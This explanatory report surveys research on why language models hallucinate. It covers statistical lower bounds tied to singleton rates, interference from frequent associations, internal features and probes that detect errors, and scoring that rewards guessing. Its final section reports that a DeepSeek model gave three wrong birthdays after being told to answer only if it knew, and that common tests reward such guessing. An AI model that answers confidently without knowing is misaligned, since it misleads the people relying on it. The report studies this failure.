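Some of a base model's errors follow from the statistics of its training text, however well the model is designed. Researchers have proved lower limits on the rate of such errors, and those limits depend on how many facts the training text states exactly once. This connection comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed.

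### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a random sample of legal writing contains a million documents, each stating the outcome of one court ruling. Of these, 800,000 cover 50,000 rulings that each appear at least twice. The other 200,000 each cover a ruling that appears only once in the sample, called a singleton. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of documents, or 20%. The estimate uses this rate, not the singletons' 80% share of the 250,000 distinct rulings.

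The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source covers a ruling that the sample does not contain. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the singleton rate, so about one in five further documents should cover such a ruling. If one document is removed from the sample at random, its ruling is absent from the remaining 999,999 documents only if that ruling is a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. A new document is in almost the same position, because it comes from the same source and is compared with a sample of almost the same size.

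The method does not require knowing how many rulings exist or how unevenly the source covers them. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that, with *N* documents, the estimate lies within 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*N*) of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, the margin is about half a percentage point for a million documents and 16 points for a thousand.

The missing mass weights each ruling by how often the source mentions it. A ruling that no document ever discusses adds nothing to the missing mass, even though a client may ask about it. A larger sample may also lower the singleton rate only slowly. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that where a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant share of the distinct items often appears exactly once, however large the sample grows. New documents then keep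 introducing new items.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove a lower limit on how often a base model produces false statements. They chose conditions that favour the model. The training documents contain no errors, each states at most one fact, and all are drawn independently from an unchanging source. The model writes without a prompt, so no misleading question can cause a mistake.

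Their proof concerns arbitrary statements, whose truth nobody can work out from other facts. One example is a report that a particular person ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The proof rests on three premises about such statements.

One premise is sparsity, which means that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. For every lunch somebody ate, there are a great many others that person could have eaten but didn't. If *F* is the set of true statements and *H* the set of false ones, the premise requires |*F*|/|*H*| to be tiny.

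The argument also assumes regularity: given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to produce each one equally often. The training data therefore don't help distinguish true unseen statements from false ones.

The last is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for each group of statements to which it assigns the same probability, the total probability it gives the group matches the share of the source's documents that make those statements. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Calibration does not require accuracy, since a model that gave every statement the same probability would be calibrated. Miscalibration measures how far a model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

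With probability at least 99%, a model trained on *n* documents then satisfies

false-statement rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300|*F*|/|*H*| − 7/√*n*

For the invented rulings, suppose there are a million plausible false statements for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so the share of the model's statements that are false is at least 19.3% minus any miscalibration.

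Unseen rulings come up in the source 20% of the time, so a calibrated model must make unseen statements at least about that often. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of its unseen statements are false.

A model that only repeated its training documents would never make a false statement. But it would give 100% of its probability to rulings that account for only 80% of what the source produces. Its miscalibration would be at least 20 points, which is enough to cancel the singleton rate, so the formula would no longer imply a minimum rate of false statements.

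The premises alone cannot force a false-statement rate higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala demonstrate this with an algorithm that spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen statements and the rest evenly over the seen ones. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its false-statement rate never exceeds the singleton rate. It would be useless as a language model, because it would be as likely to mention an obscure fence dispute as a famous Supreme Court case.

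The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts the sample has missed. The proof holds even for a model with perfect memory, which would recall every singleton correctly. The storage experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that real models forget much of what they see only a few times, so a real base model probably gets many singletons wrong too, and its error rate exceeds the lower limit.

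The argument does not explain every kind of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear more than once in training text, since even an uncited paper may be listed on its author's CV, on a university's website and in several indexes. The missing mass for references should therefore be low. They suggest that invented references may instead come from limited model capacity, which fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models produce more accurate references.

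Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control closely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which may be why the share of false records increased only half as fast as the singleton rate.

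Miao and Kearns also trained small transformer models, the type behind modern chatbots, on invented biographies. They trained one, T5-small, on data with a singleton rate of 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Miscalibration rose, and the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models produce more false statements, while early repetition reduced their rate by 8–10%. Miscalibration alone therefore does not prevent errors, and its effect depends on which statements gain probability. Repetition does not supply missing facts, but Miao and Kearns think it helps by steering a model towards facts it has learned with confidence. They warn that the model may state the repeated facts too often.

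### Judging a statement and producing one

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument beyond arbitrary facts by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. They proved that a model which judges badly must also produce errors:

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the base model produces an erroneous statement. *V* is the set of valid plausible statements, *E* is the set of erroneous plausible statements, and |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of these sets.

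The term err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid", is the model's error rate on an imaginary test. Half the test statements are valid and drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The model classifies a statement as valid if it assigns that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. The term δ, a simple measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to all statements above this threshold and the total that the training distribution assigns to them.

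Suppose the statements give the day of the year on which each court ruled, and the model puts every ruling in its sample above the threshold and everything else below. It wrongly rejects 20% of the valid half of the test and accepts none of the errors, so it misjudges 10% of the whole test. Doubling that gives 20%, the same figure as before. Every correct date has 364 wrong alternatives, so subtracting |*V*|/|*E*| lowers the result by only about 0.3 percentage points.

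The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The test picks any given erroneous statement with probability 1/(2|*E*|). If that statement is above the threshold, the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the test's probability. The valid statements that the model wrongly rejects are below the threshold, and in the example they account for 20% of the training distribution. The model must also give statements below the threshold about 20% of its own probability, to within δ. Each valid statement there receives at most 1/|*E*|, so together they receive no more than |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the probability below the threshold goes to errors.

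Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to training text. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the loss. The steepness of the loss with respect to that factor is exactly δ, so δ is zero once no small adjustment to the factor helps. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions was close to its accuracy after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. These measurements are only indirect evidence about free text, which allows far more possible statements.

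The formula also covers errors that are not caused by scarce data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from the previous two. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", its prediction depends only on the words "out of" in both cases. It can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it errs at least half the time, even if the training text contains both sentences thousands of times.

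### Adding questions and "I don't know"

People usually ask a model questions, and training text sometimes contains admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues therefore proved a version in which each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With probability at least 99%,

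err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and "min" selects the question with the fewest. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The main step of the proof is a thought experiment. The answer to an unseen question cannot have influenced training, so one can imagine drawing it at random after training ends. The model can then do no better than chance at judging possible answers to that question.

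The correction terms are large when there are few training examples. For questions about dates with a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% minus δ with a million training examples and about 19% minus δ with a billion.

Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text does not remove these errors. Suppose the source answers an obscure question 40% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 60%. A calibrated base model that never saw the answer would imitate those proportions, so it would guess 40% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore reject the idea that error-free training text with plenty of abstentions would solve most of the problem.

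### Probability outside the training data

The argument does not require calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace it with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They still assume sparsity and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but they drop the premise about how often the source makes unseen statements.

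Let *K* be the maximum number of true statements, |*U*| the number of plausible statements absent from the training data, and ε the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − ε,

false-statement rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(ε|*U*|))

With a million true statements, a trillion unseen ones and ε set at 1%, the bracket equals 0.9999, so almost everything the model generates beyond its training data is false. A calibrated model must generate statements beyond its data whenever there is any missing mass, but an uncalibrated model that does so has the same problem.

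The result also shows that more data alone cannot eliminate false statements while the innovation rate stays above zero. Without the premise about frequency, one of Kalai and Vempala's correction terms grows with the number of training documents until their formula guarantees nothing, which left open the possibility that a large enough collection might eliminate false statements. Das and Srivastava's formula does not contain the number of documents. More data can still help by turning unseen rulings into seen ones, which lowers the innovation rate.

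Their results give a much weaker guarantee when they start from the missing mass, because the guaranteed rate is then divided by *K* + 1. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees a false-statement rate of at least only 0.00002%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The strong conclusion therefore requires knowing how much probability the model itself gives to unseen statements.

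The framework also defines truth narrowly. A statement counts as true if the source could produce it and as a hallucination otherwise, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement that is not in Wikipedia. Even a correct calculation of a small company's free cash flow counts as a hallucination if no document in the source would contain the result.

Das and Srivastava ran small experiments that support the theory only weakly. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and generated new text. The share of output absent from the training data closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true. In a second experiment, with artificial biographies, every record outside the training data was false. The researchers acknowledge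 that this was to be expected from data with so little structure.

### How well the premises fit law, medicine and finance

Specialised fields contain both arbitrary facts, to which the theorems apply well, and facts that a model can partly infer. The table covers items missing from a model's training text.

| Missing item | Can a model infer it? | How well the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number of a court case | No | Well, with one right number and thousands of wrong ones |
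| Date of a ruling | Barely, since courts seldom rule at weekends | Well |
| Holding of a ruling | Partly, from statutes and precedent | Less well |
| Side effect common to a class of drugs | Often, from related drugs | Poorly |
| Exact result of a small clinical trial | Only roughly | Well |
| A company's equity, given its assets and liabilities | Yes, by subtraction | Not at all |
| A small company's lease commitments | Only roughly, from its size and industry | Well |

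A single item can combine predictable and arbitrary information. A docket number in a US federal trial court includes the year and type of case, which a model may know from the question, followed by a sequence number that it can't work out. A SNOMED code has mostly arbitrary digits followed by a predictable check digit.

Kalai and Vempala allow for some predictability by letting the most likely unseen statement be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. This multiplies the sparsity term in their formula by *r*. If precedent makes some outcomes a thousand times as likely as the average unseen statement, the term in the rulings example rises from 0.0003 to 0.3, which is larger than the 20% singleton rate it is subtracted from. The theorem then guarantees no minimum rate of false statements about holdings, although models may still get many of them wrong.

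A model can also make false statements by generalising reasonably from what it knows. Statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, share many effects, so a model that knows the class can infer a good deal about an unfamiliar member. But it would probably have underestimated the danger of cerivastatin, which its maker withdrew in 2001 because it caused severe muscle breakdown far more often than other statins. Counting singletons does not predict errors of this kind.

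Sparsity does not hold for questions with few possible answers. If an appeal can only succeed or fail, |*V*|/|*E*| equals 1, and the general formula does not guarantee any minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with *C* options, exactly one of them correct, and no option to abstain. The error rate on these questions is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the same type can achieve. With two options, a type of model that can judge no better than a coin toss must be wrong at least half the time. In practice, a model can often beat a coin toss on appeals by learning which outcome is more common.

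Specialised text also violates the assumption that documents are independent, since several websites may carry the same judgment. Counting every copy gives a lower singleton rate than removing duplicates first. The estimate therefore depends on how developers clean their data as well as on how much lawyers have written.

Calibration may vary between subjects too. Kalai and Vempala extend their theorem to several types of fact, each with its own singleton rate and miscalibration. A model that is well calibrated over all its training text could still be badly calibrated on trial-court rulings, which make up a tiny part of that text.

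### Whether false statements are inevitable

The limits are averages over statements drawn from the source, so they do not give the chance that a particular answer is wrong. In the example of the rulings, a base model with perfect memory would be right about every ruling in its sample and wrong about almost all the others it mentioned. A law firm may also ask about a different mix of rulings than the source contains. If half of its questions concerned rulings missing from the sample, and the model always answered, about half of all its answers would be wrong, even though the singleton rate is 20%.

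The theorems concern base models. They do not show that a finished assistant must make false statements, since it may abstain or look things up. Popular accounts often go further than the theorems. IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a guide for university researchers, cites the 2025 paper and states that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable", though it adds that they may become less frequent. It also cites a news article with the phrase "mathematically inevitable" in its headline.

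Kalai and colleagues make the same objection. They describe a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate. By their formula, a language model that never errs must be badly calibrated, but developers could still build one. In a December 2025 talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

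Das and Srivastava suggest accounting for retrieval by treating the retrieved documents as an addition to the training data. A ruling that the software can fetch then no longer counts as missing, but the system still makes errors if it says things that are in neither the training data nor the documents. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output may reduce false statements even if the model continues to say new things.

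In OpenAI's summary of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. They add that this may be easier for a small model than a large one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in that language, while one with a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. If the model abstains, a lawyer who asks about a missing ruling still gets no answer. Abstaining also works only if the model can detect which answers it lacks, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring methods discourage abstaining.

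## Why a gap is filled with something plausible

The statistical limits imply that a base model will make false statements about rulings missing from its training text. Those statements look much like true ones, largely because the model learns form and content from very different amounts of text. It learns what case citations, dosage lines and earnings figures look like from millions of examples, but it can learn a particular citation only from the few documents that contain it. Where the training text has little or nothing on an item, the model can therefore reproduce the format but has to guess the details.

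### An invented citation, slot by slot

Suppose someone asks a closed-book model for a Missouri appeals court decision on who must pay for a boundary fence, and the model replies with this invented case:

*Halvorsen v. Pruitt*, 214 S.W.3d 687 (Mo. Ct. App. 2007)

"S.W.3d" stands for the third series of the *South Western Reporter*, which prints decisions from Missouri and four other states. The number before it is the volume, and the number after it is the page where the case begins.

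Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The distribution is sharp if one or two tokens have nearly all the probability, and flat if many tokens share it. The table shows what one would expect from a model that has read many Missouri citations but has no suitable case to recall.

| Slot | Text | Distribution | What the model can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
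| First party | Halvorsen | Flat, over thousands of names | How common each surname is in case names |
| Link | v. | Sharp | Nearly every case name has it |
| Second party | Pruitt | Flat | The kinds of people and companies that have property disputes |
| Volume | 214 | Flat, over several hundred numbers | The range of volumes that exist |
| Reporter | S.W.3d | Sharp | The word "Missouri" in the question |
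| Page | 687 | Flat, over nearly a thousand numbers | The usual length of a volume |
| Court | Mo. Ct. App. | Sharp | The question and the reporter |
| Year | 2007 | Sharp once the volume is there | Other citations to the same volume |

Once the model has written a citation's volume number, other citations to that volume in the training text narrow the year to a small range. A fabricated citation can therefore be internally consistent, with a year that fits its volume and a court that fits its reporter. The volume is also real, so a lawyer who looks up the cited page will probably find part of an unrelated opinion. If the series had 700 volumes of 900 pages each, a blind guess at the volume and page of a particular case would be right about once in 630,000 attempts.

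The model still gives a specific page because of how software turns its scores into text. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called temperature. The probabilities always add up to 1, however little the model has to go on, and the software then picks one token. It can pick words that admit ignorance only if they have a reasonable probability at that point, and hardly any document has "I don't know" after "214 S.W.3d". The reader sees "687" whether its probability was 99% or 0.2%.

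A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable but no more accurate. Suppose page 687 has a probability of 0.24% at *T* = 1 and page 512 has 0.20%, making the first 1.2 times as likely as the second. At *T* = 0.2, it is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable page, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

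Anthropic found an example in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Run as a base model, without the chat format, it completed a sentence about the sport of an unknown person, Michael Batkin, with "Pickleball", and nothing marked this as a guess.

Much the same happens in dosage lines and company accounts. In a dosage line for a rarely prescribed drug, the model can easily predict "mg" and "twice daily", and it is likely to fill in a common tablet strength such as 10 or 50. In a sentence about a small company's earnings, it can infer the currency, the word "million" and perhaps the rough size of the figure, but the remaining digits are close to arbitrary. In an extreme case, small models fill a reference template with the same few surnames.

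### When a frequent neighbour displaces the right item

A model may also have learned the right item and still produce a different one that appears more often with the same words in its training text. This is called interference, and it usually produces a real item in the wrong place rather than a fabrication. In one form, which researchers call knowledge overshadowing, common knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge. For example, a question about a little-known state ruling on police questioning uses most of the same words as discussions of *Miranda v. Arizona*, so a model may answer with *Miranda*'s holding.

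Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe interference as a competition between "keys", the associations that a prompt can activate. In one example, a model must choose which physicist, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Training text links Einstein to special relativity so often that the model may pick him despite the word "not".

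Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, express the competition as a ratio:

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ [π(right key) / π(wrong key)] × [P(query | right key) / P(query | wrong key)]

Here π is how often a key occurred in pretraining, and the second bracket compares how strongly the training text connects each key with the wording of the question. The formula assumes that the model has learned the answer each key leads to, and that the rest of the prompt favours neither key. Suppose the wrong key is ten times as frequent, but the question's wording is connected four times as strongly with the right key. The wrong answer is still 10/4, or 2.5, times as likely as the right one.

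Hu and colleagues tested four model families on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. When the prompt included only the two names, the models had to recall everything else, and their error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

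The researchers also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. Depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both correctly in between 36% and 80% of the errors. It missed both in at most 5.5%. It missed one of the two in the remaining 20% to 59%, so partial ignorance may still account for many of the mistakes. A correct answer to a separate question can also be a lucky guess.

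Hu and colleagues conclude that the interference comes from specific links, such as between a person and an award. A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors, because every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as was the case in 61% of the questions. With its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the others. Models also did better when at least one of the two scientists was very famous, which fits the finding that they are more accurate on densely covered subjects.

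Interference can occur even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. For example, many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. All these results are correlational, because the researchers could not see or change the models' training text.

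Tong and colleagues invented 100 people in 50 pairs, wrote 40 training sentences about each person, and varied how often those sentences linked the person to each of two institutions. In the balanced version, each person had two sentences linking them to each institution. In the most lopsided version, one member of each pair had 28 sentences for the first institution and two for the second, and the other member had the reverse. The remaining sentences stated a neutral fact, so the amount of text about each person stayed the same across versions.

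They used these sentences to train the last four blocks of layers in three existing models, each with about 3 billion parameters. The models then read biographies of both members of a pair and chose the one who matched a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so only other facts in the prompt identified the right person.

The institution still influenced the choice. The researchers compared how strongly a model favoured the wrong name when training had linked the shared institution to the wrong person and when training had linked it to the right person. They measured the difference in average log-probability per token.

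| Model | Balanced training | Most lopsided training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The largest value means that the wrong name became about 1.8 times as probable per token, relative to the right one. The effect grew with the imbalance in all three models, though it was slight in Llama 3.2, and the trend was positive in each of nine runs. Because every run started from the same published model and only the frequencies differed, this is causal evidence that relative frequency shifts a model's preferences. However, the evidence comes from brief further training of small models, and a shift in preference doesn't always change the answer.

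A second experiment changed the questions instead of the training. Tong and colleagues took 91 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly. In each, one phrase favoured the right scientist and another favoured the wrong one. When the model answered each question ten more times, it named the right scientist 37.9% of the time. Blanking out the phrase that favoured the wrong scientist raised this to 52.4%, and blanking out the phrase that favoured the right one lowered it to 15.4%. Blanking out an unrelated phrase made almost no difference. The misleading phrases therefore helped cause these errors, although the researchers had picked questions where such an effect was likely.

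Interference probably explains only a minority of errors on ordinary factual questions. Tong and colleagues sorted errors by apparent cause and attributed 35% of those on the scientist questions to a competing association, but only 11% of those on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They attributed 85% of the TriviaQA errors to missing or wrong knowledge. They used different sorting rules for each set, so the comparison is rough. The two papers share three researchers and the scientist questions, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

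Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, found related effects in small models trained from scratch on artificial networks of linked points. The models had to find a route between two points, sometimes using only the links listed in the prompt. Early in training, they often used links that existed in the full network but were not listed in the prompt. Models trained on only 0.1% of the available examples kept doing so however long training continued. Late in training, the models began to skip steps on frequently travelled routes, as if a direct link existed, and their wrong answers shifted towards the best-connected points and away from rarely visited ones. In law, the equivalent error might be to attribute a rule to a landmark case and omit the obscure ruling that established it.

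### How a false item shapes the text after it

A model writes each token on the basis of everything before it, including its own earlier output. The probability of a whole answer is a product of such steps:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the earlier text always came from an existing document, so the model learned to continue it in a way that fits. Once the model has written *Halvorsen v. Pruitt*, it continues from the invented case just as it does from the user's question. If the user asks for a summary, the most probable continuation describes a landowner called Halvorsen, a neighbour called Pruitt and a quarrel over a fence. The summary may describe Missouri's fence law correctly, which makes the invented case more convincing.

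A model can become committed to giving an answer before it writes anything false. If an answer opens with "The leading case is", nearly every likely continuation is a case name. An admission of ignorance fits much better at the start of the answer or of a new sentence. Models can go back and correct themselves, and those that reason before answering have more chances to do so, but the text already written makes them more likely to continue.

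Asking the original question again in a new conversation removes the invented citation from the prompt, whereas asking "Are you sure this case exists?" in the same conversation leaves it there. If the first answer came from flat distributions, the new one will probably give different parties and a different page, which is a useful warning. Interference is harder to catch this way, because the model may give the same frequent neighbour every time. Hu and colleagues tried three detectors that look for uncertainty, for example by comparing repeated answers, on the scientist questions whose deciding facts Llama 3.1 8B had learned. The detectors' AUROC scores for telling wrong answers from right ones were between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing.

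### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Some models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of "features", many of which match recognisable concepts. They asked Gemma 2 models, small open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

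Across all four entity types, one feature was active almost only for known entities and the other almost only for unknown ones. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

The researchers then changed the features directly. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These results show that the features causally affect the model's behaviour, and the effects were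 similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To strengthen a feature, the researchers added a signal about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so these tests show what a feature can do more than how much it does in ordinary use. The removal test is better evidence of the unknown-entity feature's normal role.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also affected recall by reducing attention to an entity's name in the layers that retrieve facts about it, even for known entities.

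Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, features for known entities suppress the model's default refusal. Haiku guessed a sport for Michael Batkin when completing a sentence, but as a chat assistant it replied that it could find no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features, the assistant named a seemingly random sport instead. This too is causal evidence, but the changes to the features had to be large, and strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

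This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. Specialised questions often combine a familiar name with an obscure detail, such as a large bank's lease commitments. If the same mechanism applies to these questions, a model may be more likely to invent a detail about a familiar bank than about a company it doesn't recognise. None of these experiments tested legal, medical or financial questions.

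Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied to the answer rather than the name. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation". This result is a correlation, since they did not test whether changing the feature changes the answers.

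### Detecting errors from internal activations

A detector can be useful even if the signals it uses don't cause the errors, but it has to work in the field where people use it. Earlier research found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers could predict wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether such neurons also predict errors in other fields. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six fields. For each field, they trained a classifier that picked out a small set of predictive neurons, then tested it on all six.

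The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 in their own field and 0.56 in the others. The table shows the averages for four of the fields.

| Trained on | General knowledge | Law | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucinations in different fields involve different neurons, which would make a detector developed on trivia of little use to a law firm or a bank. But the tasks differed in kind as well as subject. The legal task was to identify the correct holding of a case, the financial task was to judge whether a statement was positive or negative, and the general-knowledge questions asked for facts. The study also counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so its legal and financial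 results provide little evidence about fabricated cases or figures. The selected neurons varied with the random seed, and the sets overlapped only moderately.

The neurons did not appear to cause the errors. In three of the models, Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off or amplified them up to threefold. Error rates changed by less than one percentage point, and the changes were not statistically significant. They warn that suppressing the wrong neurons could increase errors in another field, but this experiment gives no sign of it.

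In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested detection on financial questions with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The main test used about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which asks for calculations based on excerpts from company filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts at the question all agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong.

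Wang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find these errors using activations from about two-thirds of the way through each model. One version used the activations from just before the answer began, and another used their average over the whole answer. Wang compared the probes with signals from the output, such as token probabilities and the model's own assessment of whether its answer was true. The table gives the AUROC for confident answers.

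| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

Activations from before the first word of an answer were nearly as informative as those from the full text, so many of these errors were partly predictable before the model had written anything to stay consistent with. Some of this predictability may only reflect how hard the question was. In a pilot test, a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen3 still scored 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text. The probes on trained models should be judged against that figure instead of 0.5, which makes the result for Llama modest.

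The probe could still help a firm decide which answers to check. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen3's answers that the probe rated most suspicious, they would catch 45% of all its errors, compared with 37% if they relied on the model's own verdicts and 20% if they chose at random. But AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when a probe trained on FinQA was tested on a second set of financial questions, or the reverse, so a new task may need a new probe even within finance.

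Wang's results are correlational, and they don't test recall of thinly covered facts, because the prompt included the relevant part of the filing. Most of the confident errors came from using the wrong calculation or leaving out a required figure. Tong and colleagues provide some evidence on missing knowledge. Their detector combines internal activations with the effects of blanking out phrases in the question. On the scientist questions, its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.91 when the model knew the deciding facts, but 0.79 over all the questions, including those where the model didn't know them.

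## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

Some models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, yet they often answer when they lack the fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. It lacked the date, and it answered anyway. These are separate faults, and the share of questions a model gets wrong is the product of the two:

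wrong answers = (share of questions not answered correctly) × (share of those that get a wrong answer)

Thin training text mainly raises the first factor. Developers can lower the second without adding a single document to that text.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero, even for a blind guess at someone's birthday.

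A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. Answering then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model that is 60% confident gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 40% confident loses 0.2. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). Answering at 60% confidence then loses 0.6 points on average, while answering at 80% gains 0.2.

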